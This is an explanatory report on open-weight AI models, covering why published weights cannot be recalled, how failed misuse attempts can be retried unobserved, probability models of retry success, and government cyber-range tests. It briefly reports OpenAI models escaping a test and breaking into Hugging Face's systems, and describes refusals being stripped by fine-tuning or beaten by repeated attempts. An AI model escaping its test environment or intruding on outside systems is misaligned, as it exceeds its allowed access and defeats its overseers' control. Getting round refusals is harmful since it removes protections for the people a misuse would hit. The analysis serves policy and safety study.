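# Open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled and the cost of failed misuse attempts

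## What changes when a model's weights are published

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, run and change. Many of the best-known models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not open-weight. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, and people use the model through a website or an app. If a customer wants to do harm, the company can monitor their use, refuse their requests and close their account. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this to a person who has downloaded them, and it cannot take the file back.

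### Weights, fine-tuning and access

Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. To run the finished model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to turn an input into an output, which costs far less than training.

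Running a published model still costs money, and larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At two bytes per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. Anyone running it at full size must own or rent a bank of data-centre chips. Other open models are much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one that fits on a phone and works without a signal, diagnosing diseased cassava leaves for farmers in East Africa.

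Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of data, to change what it does. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so a hospital can afford to adapt somebody else's model to write medical notes. The same procedure can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

Under hosted access, the user sends a request to the provider's computers, gets an answer back and never holds the weights. If there is no other way in, people speak of API-only access, after the application programming interface through which software sends such requests. Some providers even let customers fine-tune a hosted model without handing over the file. Access therefore comes in degrees, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line that matters at the point where the public can download the weights. That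 seems right, because every control short of that point depends on the provider's computers doing the work. (Open-weight is also a weaker term than open-source. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, published its score for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights and offered the model only through its own apps and API. On 4 November the company posted the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Moonshot can still sell hosted access, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Customers who use the model that way are still subject to whatever controls Moonshot applies. The useful comparison is therefore between hosted and downloaded copies,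 which can be copies of the same model.

### The controls a host has

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the model itself, chiefly by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the host's computers. For example, Anthropic automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The table lists the main safeguards that run outside the model.

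| Control | What a host does | What remains for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Asks customers who they are before granting access, or before granting the riskiest abilities | Nothing |
| Filters | Screens requests and answers, and blocks some of them | Nothing, unless the user chooses to install a filter |
| Monitoring | Keeps logs and looks for suspicious patterns | Nothing |
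| Rate limits | Caps the requests an account can make in a given time | The speed of the user's own hardware |
| Bans | Closes the account | Nothing |
| Patches | Repairs the model or its filters for every customer at once | A corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Removal from download sites, while existing copies go on working |

Removal, in the last row, does a little more than it may appear to. Bengio and colleagues think that taking a model off sites such as Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of casual users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. The whole right-hand column also has a partial exception, because a company that rents out computers to run a large model knows who pays the bill. But that company has a much less direct view of the conversation than one that serves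 the model.

Publishing a model's weights removes the imperfect controls listed in the middle column. Bengio and colleagues report that people who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate, even though developers have made it harder.

A model's refusals are part of its weights and so are published with them, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. Most people who want a model stripped in this way need not do the work themselves, because they can download one that somebody else has stripped and shared. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. By May 2026 the site listed more than 6,000 models stripped by one popular method alone, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never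 say 'no'* (2026). These are counts of files, and many people presumably download such models only because they are impatient with refusals.

### Irrevocability and unobserved retries

Publishing a model's weights usually has two effects at once. The developer can no longer undo the release, and users can fail, adjust and try again without anyone noticing. Because these effects usually occur together, discussions of open weights often confuse them.

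Publishing a model's weights makes the model impossible to recall and can let people fail at misuse unobserved, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a company offers a model through an API but keeps no logs and never looks at what its customers do. It can switch the model off at any time, but until it does, customers can make as many failed attempts as they like without being noticed. Now suppose a developer publishes a model so large that almost everybody uses it through hosting companies, which filter and keep records. The developer can never recall the weights, but the hosting companies see most of the failed attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough to somewhat resemble this second case, but a group with money can rent the chips to run it privately.

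Publishing a model's weights is irrevocable, and it lets people retry failed misuse attempts unobserved. These two properties cause different problems. If a developer learns six months after release that a model is more dangerous than the tests suggested, it can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published. That would be true even if every user made only one attempt. Irrevocability also affects innocent users. Bengio and colleagues note that businesses which build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and its developer cannot make sure that they adopt a fix. Unobserved retries would be a problem even if the developer could erase every copy a year later, because a patient person could fail many times and learn from those failures before then.

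In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, from vetted users to the general public. This delays the point after which the model can't be recalled and gives the developer a chance to find mistakes before then. It doesn't stop people from privately retrying failed misuse attempts after the weights are published, so that problem needs a different remedy.

Some evidence suggests that certain offenders choose open models for privacy, rather than because the models cannot be recalled. Casper reports that people who generate sexual images of children favour open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there is little opportunity for moderation.

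The same privacy is one of the main attractions of open weights for other users. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, studied open models in 2024 and listed among their benefits that people can use them without sharing data with third parties. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its Ergo model partly because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. The privacy that lets a law firm keep its clients' files from an AI company also lets a criminal hide failed attempts from that company, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove it only for criminals.

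### What a failed attempt costs

An attempt is one complete try at a harmful task, whether or not it succeeds. A person's retry budget is the number of attempts they can make before running out of money, time, access or freedom. The cost of failure is the amount by which each failed attempt reduces that budget. It has five parts: computing cost, time, lost access, warning given to defenders, and legal or physical danger. Publishing a model's weights eliminates one of these parts, reduces another and leaves the other three largely unchanged.

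Publishing a model's weights entirely removes the risk of losing access after a failed misuse attempt. A host that detects a failed attempt may close the customer's account, and the customer may find it harder to open a new one if the host checks identities. Someone with a downloaded copy has no account to lose and can keep trying after any number of failures.

Computing still costs money after a model's weights are published, but the user pays for chips, rent or electricity instead of paying a host. With a small model on a computer the user already owns, an extra attempt costs almost nothing. With a very large model, it may well cost more than a hosted attempt, since hosts spread their hardware over many customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost of turning published security fixes into a working attack on a web browser with an open-weight model at roughly $1,000, which is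 a trivial expense for a criminal business but not for a teenager. Some people will avoid paying even that. Research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, reported in Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, found that criminals can easily take over computers on which other people run open models, leaving the owners to pay for the computing.

Publishing the weights also does little to shorten a misuse attempt. A downloaded model answers no faster than a hosted one, and usually more slowly on modest hardware. The user saves the hours otherwise spent rewording refused requests or replacing closed accounts, but uses some of them to set up the model. Any laboratory or workshop work takes as long as before.

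Publishing a model's weights reduces the warning that defenders, including the host, the police and the intended target, get of an attack. A failed attempt to misuse a hosted model can leave a record, and a host that notices it can tighten its filters or alert somebody before any harm occurs. A downloaded copy gives the host no such early warning, though warnings can still come later. An attacker who tests a break-in on a real company's network still risks showing up in that company's logs, whichever model helped. An order for a dangerous stretch of DNA still goes to a supplier, and Bengio and colleagues list screening by such suppliers among the defences outside the model.

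Publishing a model's weights lowers the legal risk of attempting misuse, because it reduces the early warning that can help catch attackers. The penalties for crimes such as fraud and murder stay the same, and toxic chemicals remain as dangerous to handle.

How much publication reduces the losses from a failed attempt depends on the task. If a person can carry out and check every step on a private computer, the main consequences of failure may have been losing access to the model and giving others early warning, and publication removes both. If the task needs materials, premises and accomplices, most of the losses come from those, and publication doesn't reduce them. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A good model may substitute for some of the knowledge and skill, but not for infrastructure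 such as a laboratory.

### The dispute over release

All this matters more because open-weight models are capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that, as of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads them overall and Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, leads the American ones. Raschka finds that publicly available closed models had reached the same general scores about three and six months before, respectively.

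In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners would work with the model under controlled conditions during that time, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of security work, and they treat the restriction as permanent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

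*Media Monitor* contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells hosted access and Nvidia sells chips to people who run models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, makes a case for openness that does not depend on Nvidia's sales. She says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. For now the law lets developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

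The two camps agree on more than the public debate suggests. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publication may outweigh the added risk. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the computer scientist who directs the university's Critical Machine Learning Lab says that removing safety features has greater consequences as models become more powerful. Together these points suggest that publication becomes too risky above some level of capability, and many developers have written thresholds of some kind into their safety policies. Zhang notes that crossing a high threshold can keep a model from being released publicly at all, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos because of its hacking abilities. He adds that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available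 but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

Once a model's weights are published, its developer cannot recall them, and people can retry failed misuse attempts in private. People disagree about whether these changes ever justify withholding the weights, and if so, above what threshold. They also disagree about what the threshold should measure. Some would use what the model can do, and others its marginal risk, which is the extra risk its release creates beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

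## How repeated attempts add up under hosted and open access

A model that fails at a harmful task nine times in ten can still be useful to someone who can keep trying. Its usefulness depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the number of attempts the person can make and the cost of each one. Simple probability connects these quantities and shows how much a host gains by closing the accounts of people whose failures it notices.

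### The chance and cost of eventual success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and thirty give about 96%.

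Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and let E be the average amount a person spends to succeed if they never give up. They always pay c for the first attempt. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, they are back where they started and will spend another E on average. So E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p. With p = 0.1, a success costs as much as ten attempts on average, but someone who wants to be 96% sure of succeeding has to budget for thirty.

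### What closing accounts changes

For someone with a downloaded copy, n is limited only by money and time. For someone using a hosted model, a failure may also end the series. Suppose the host closes the account after a failed attempt with probability q. The attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails and costs the person their account with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the person simply tries again from the same position. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so the chance of succeeding before the account closes depends only on how likely success is compared with closure:

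chance of success per account = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a person with one account succeeds with probability 0.1/0.28, or about 36%. With five accounts, the chance of succeeding on at least one is about 89%. If the host is much more watchful, with q = 0.9, the chances fall to about 11% with one account and 44% with five. These values of q are illustrations, not measurements of any real host. The table adds a harder task and an easier one.

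| Access | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, q = 0.9 | 1% | 11% | 53% |
| Five accounts, q = 0.9 | 5% | 44% | 98% |
| One account, q = 0.2 | 5% | 36% | 83% |
| Five accounts, q = 0.2 | 22% | 89% | over 99% |
| Thirty open attempts | 26% | 96% | over 99% |

Closing accounts helps most when the model is unreliable at the task, so bans protect less as models improve. If the model succeeds half the time, even the watchful host's bans stop almost nobody who has five accounts, and the host has to rely on refusals and filters to keep attempts from working.

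On the hardest task, thirty attempts with an open model do only slightly better than five accounts with the laxer host, which together last for roughly two dozen attempts. The advantage of a downloaded copy is that its user can keep trying after thirty. At p = 0.01, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The difficulty of getting a new account matters as much as how often the host catches misuse. At p = 0.1, a person fails nine times on average for each success. They lose their account with probability q at each failure, so they must replace 1.8 accounts on average if q is 0.2 and 8.1 if q is 0.9. If a new account takes two minutes and an email address, replacing even 8.1 of them is only a nuisance, and the host gains very little by catching nearly every failure. If a new account requires a verified passport, most people can't replace the first one they lose.

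The formula probably somewhat overstates what an attacker can achieve through hosted access. It treats a person's accounts as unconnected, although a host may link them, and it assumes that the host never reacts to a success. It also uses the same p for hosted and open attempts, although a hosted model's filters may lower p. Refusals can have the opposite effect, because repeated attempts can overcome them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals. A host can at least count repeated refusals against an account.

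### Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model must complete a 32-step attack, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps run from reconnaissance to stealing data, and the later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

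*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the cyber range in one of ten runs. The model reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, reached step 11. The most capable American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the range in six and seven of ten runs. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

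The network was an easy target. The model began with access to it, and the designers had built in a route to the end. Nobody was defending the network, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The account formula also applies to a defended network if q is the chance that the defenders notice a failure and shut the attacker out. An attacker does not lower that chance by downloading the weights.

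The testers stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the one-in-ten figure depends on that limit. AISI judged in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A person with a downloaded copy can set any limit. Raising it increases both c and p, so whether c/p falls depends on the task.

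Kimi K3's one success in ten runs shows that it can complete the range, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how many attempts an attacker should expect to need. Putting p = 0.1 into the formulas gives a 96% chance of success in thirty runs, but the usual 95% confidence interval for p stretches from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker would need two or three runs on average if p were 45%, while at 0.3% they would need several hundred, and thirty runs would give less than a 10% chance of success.

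### The price of a run

AISI calculated what a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges costs at the developers' advertised prices. The figure was roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. (AISI rented the open models from other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.)

On these figures, someone could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But the models differ in ability. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 did, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. If DeepSeek has no chance of finishing, 70 runs are worth no more than one. AISI made a fairer comparison using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so p is 1 for each and c/p is the price. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2,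 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models reliably solved, the open models were therefore 60% to 98% cheaper.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists $3.00 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million if the model has recently processed the same text, and $15.00 per million output tokens. A hundred million input tokens would therefore cost between $30 and $300. In a long attack, the model processes its own history again at every step, so most of its tokens should qualify for the lowest price. If a run used 100 million tokens in total, with 90% at that price, 9% new input and 1% output, it would cost $69.

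At $69 per run and p = 0.1, each success costs $690 on average. Over the confidence interval for p, that cost ranges from about $155 to about $27,000, so uncertainty about Kimi K3's ability matters far more here than uncertainty about its price.

Publication also creates competition over c, since any company may host the model, subject to its licence. Doubleword, one such company, charges half of Moonshot's prices to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for an answer. That wait would slow an attack in which every step depends on the last, but it suits someone who wants thousands of independent answers to one question. These are all hosted prices, and running such a large model privately probably costs more.

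*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in a more recent test, Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into a better-protected simulated network in three of ten runs, at about $42 per successful run. If each run costs $42 whether or not it succeeds, an attacker would spend about $140 per success.

### Why success can level off

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model succeeds with p = 0.2 against half of an attacker's targets and can never succeed against the other half. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1, and for that average the formula predicts that the attacker will break into 65% of the targets after ten attempts on each and 96% after thirty. The attacker would actually break into about 45% after ten attempts and just under 50% after thirty, and further attempts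 could not raise the share above 50%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that whenever the chance of success varies between problems, applying the simple formula to the average chance overestimates actual success. Early attempts tend to solve the easy problems, so later attempts go increasingly to the hard ones. As attempts increase, the success rate levels off at the share of problems the model can solve at all.

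In the example, ten failures against one target lower the chance that it is breakable from 50% to about 10%. The next attempt then has about a 2% chance of succeeding, so it makes sense for the attacker to switch targets. A criminal willing to rob any company can do that, and the average success rate of 0.1 is a fair guide for them if they try each target once, but someone set on a particular target cannot switch. Retries therefore help indiscriminate attackers more than the 50% ceiling suggests, and they help attackers with a single target less than the simple formula suggests.

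Kimi K3 may have reached such a ceiling in another part of the July test. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. This result gives an attacker no reason to think that a thousand more runs would help, but it doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero, since an average chance of a few per cent would often produce no successes in 41 tasks.

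Repeated attempts can also fail on long tasks even when the model can complete the early stages. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of long attack scenarios, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in. A better model can succeed where more attempts with a weaker one do not. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title completed the institute's hardest range in every finished run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

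### Evidence from repeated sampling

Researchers have studied retries mostly on harmless problems in mathematics and programming. Their usual measure, called pass@k or coverage, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2024 Brown and colleagues had models answer hundreds of problems 10,000 times each, and published a record of which answers were right. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed part of that record.

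The results differ greatly between sets of problems. A version of Meta's Llama 3 made about 10,000 attempts at each of 140 competition programming problems and never solved 87 of them. On 127 school mathematics problems, the model solved every problem but one in more than a fifth of its attempts. It solved the remaining problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, someone who made 30 attempts would have about a 4% chance of success and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model could not solve it. With 3,000 attempts, the chance would be about 98%.

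Llama 3 is an old model, and newer ones would solve many of those 87 problems. But problems at the edge of a newer model's ability may well divide in the same way, into some it solves with enough attempts and some it doesn't. On the more optimistic side, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated attempts can rapidly raise a model's success on many hard mathematics and software tasks to nearly 100%.

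Between these extremes, success often grows according to a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by averaging the retry formula over problems of different difficulty. If a set contains enough problems with very small p, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power. For example, if values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 10% takes 9 attempts and reaching 1% takes 99. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved. Under a power law, an attacker keeps making progress, but each further tenfold reduction in the unsolved share takes many times more attempts than the last.

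More capable models may gain more from repeated attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that success on short coding tests rose more steeply with the number of attempts for models trained with more computing power. Evidence from longer tasks suggests the opposite. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with dividing it among ten fresh starts. The fresh starts raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67% to 70% on a test of long software tasks. Newer models generally gained less from restarting, and a few did worse, because they made better use of one long run.

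For attacks that take many steps, an extra dollar may help the attacker more if it extends an attempt than if it pays for another one. In a study of its hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of them only after it increased the budget.

It is hard to predict from a test of ordinary size what a determined attacker could do. Singh and Singh prove that a test with n runs per task generally cannot determine how often a model would succeed in more than n attempts, even if the testers add an unlimited number of similar tasks. In the data they examined, 16 runs per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. Safety testers who forecast the result of a thousand attempts from five or ten runs are relying heavily on an assumption about how difficulty varies, which may be correct but which their data can't confirm.

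### Recognising a success

A correct answer among a thousand attempts is useful only if the user can identify it. Bay and Yearick separate the chance that a model produces a correct answer from the chance that the user selects it. Without a reliable way to check answers, the user can only choose by some rule, such as taking the most common one. More attempts then make the choice more stable but not more accurate, and if the model's most common answer is wrong, they make the user more likely to choose it.

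McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps a model that can resubmit answers to learn whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the model's success rate by 9.3 percentage points without this feedback and by 25.2 points with it. The difference was smaller on the software tasks, where the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it, perhaps because a programmer can learn a good deal by running the code. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

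An attacker breaking into a computer can often see whether they have got in, but a person following a model's instructions for making a toxin cannot tell whether the instructions worked until they have made something and tested it. Each attempt at making a toxin therefore includes the laboratory work, which raises c.

Even with software, checking can take a lot of work. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the technology company noze, describes how AI agents searching for software flaws produced 759 crashes. Manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. If v is the cost of checking a candidate, the expected cost of a success becomes (c + v)/p, and v may well be larger than c when a skilled person has to do the checking. The ratio of 84 somewhat overstates the human work, because only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest version of the software,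 and a computer can test for that by itself.

### Improvement after release

So far p has been fixed for each task, but the same weights can produce very different values of p. noze gives an example from CyberGym, a test in which a model must trigger a known software flaw. With the same model and agent software, success rose from 3.45% with the least information about the flaw to 17.12% with the most. If every task were equally hard, that would reduce the average number of attempts per success from 29 to about 6. An attacker who researches the target or writes better tools gets this kind of gain without changing the weights.

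Further training can do more. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. A base model is the product of the first and usually largest stage of training, and post-training is all the training that follows. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of them within two hours and 39 within six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 and 130. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai says hacking ability developed faster than it had expected.

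GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks in the original time limit and 39 when given three times as long. Post-training raised the total to 105 with no extra time. Anyone who failed with GLM-5.2 would have gained much more by waiting two months for its successor than by continuing to try.

Moonshot similarly post-trained Kimi K3 to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), which came out only three months after Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, although neither model completed the hardest range.

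Small improvements of this kind have a larger effect in long attacks. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and failing any one ended the run, a model would need a 93% chance of success at each step to finish one run in ten. Raising that chance to 98.4% would let it finish six in ten. The real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one within a run, but a modest gain in reliability can still make rare successes routine.

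These gains came from well-equipped laboratories that few attackers could match. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public when Z.ai trained its successor, so another laboratory or a government could have attempted the same work in private. A developer that tests a model before publishing it therefore measures p only for the tools and training methods available at the time. If p later rises, people who kept a copy can retry their failed attempts.

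## The case for withholding weights because release cannot be undone

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one, so some researchers and officials conclude that developers should withhold the weights of the most capable models, at least for a time. Few of them say developers should never publish, and most also describe open models as valuable.

### From GPT-2 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. OpenAI released the weights of the larger versions in stages because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker first and the public later. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that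 a malicious person could easily do the same and that holding back the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that comparing AI research with computer security is misleading. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so publishing the flaw tends to help defenders. Misuse of AI more often exploits social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the benefits to science and the economy, which they accepted might still justify publication.

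Publishing research most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have produced it. A very capable attacker can do the research alone, and a very incapable one can't use the results. Publishing a model's weights, as opposed to a scientific paper, especially helps people who could not have paid for the training.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave irrevocability a larger place in the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They wrote that publication has no "undo" function and that fixes spread less well for AI models than for ordinary software. An ordinary update usually improves a program for its user, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

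Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe to publish as society's defences improved. They did not claim that any 2023 model was too risky. They recommended letting testers fine-tune a model before its release, since attackers could do so afterwards.

### Warnings in 2026

By July 2026 AISI, a government body, was using similar language. It wrote that once a developer publishes weights, its options for monitoring users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently". For models with dangerous capabilities, including hacking, it described a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI did not recommend that developers withhold weights, and it listed benefits of open models, among them safety research that it could not do without access to weights.

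Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, issued a more urgent warning on 17 August in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that OpenAI had begun that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that open-weight models were only a few months behind. He expected a model due at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. He did not ask Z.ai to withhold the weights. Most of his post is advice to companies on securing their own systems.

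OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning. It sells hosted access, which open-weight models undercut. The post also recommends OpenAI's security products by name, though Brockman says competitors' tools are worth evaluating too. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a confidential prospectus in June, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

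An admission in the same post is better evidence for withholding weights than the warning. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brockman wrote that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. If a leading laboratory can make that mistake about its own models, so can a developer about to publish weights. OpenAI could still restrict its models after discovering the mistake, but a developer that had published the weights could not. The incident also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, since OpenAI still held the weights when its models attacked Hugging Face.

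Z.ai's own statement is harder to dismiss as self-interested. The company co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are released. It concludes that developers of open-weight models should set more conservative limits on capability when they test before release.

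### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the logic of irreversible choices for land development in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year. An owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is permanent. If people will know more next year about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has a value beyond the benefits of the forest itself, because the owner can use that knowledge to decide. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or simply option value.

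A two-period example shows how this argument applies to weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits of 10 in each period, while hosted access brings 8. The model has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is, it does 60 in harm in each period that people can use it, and the developer discovers this only after the first period.

Publishing at once brings benefits of 20 and an expected harm of 0.1 × 120 = 12, for a net value of 8. Hosting brings benefits of 8 in the first period, with an expected harm of 6. If the model proves harmful, the developer withdraws it. Otherwise, with 90% probability, it brings another 8 in the second period, which adds 7.2 on average. Hosting therefore has a net value of 8 + 7.2 − 6 = 9.2.

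Hosting comes out ahead only because the developer can withdraw the model. Publishing looks better in each period taken alone, at 10 − 6 = 4 against 8 − 6 = 2 for hosting. The example also assumes that a harmful model does as much damage hosted as published, so hosting gains nothing from its filters and bans.

The developer has an even better plan, which is to host the model first and publish it once it has proved harmless.

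| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 − 12 | 8 |
| Host, and withdraw if harmful | 8 − 6 + 0.9 × 8 | 9.2 |
| Host, then publish if harmless | 8 − 6 + 0.9 × 10 | 11 |

The plan in the last row is a staged release. On these numbers, the option-value argument supports delaying publication rather than ruling it out, much as Seger and colleagues proposed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of the capabilities, risks and regulation of advanced open-weight models, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

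Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the gain from choosing after the knowledge arrives instead of relying on today's averages:

option value = E[max(outcomes)] − max(E[outcomes])

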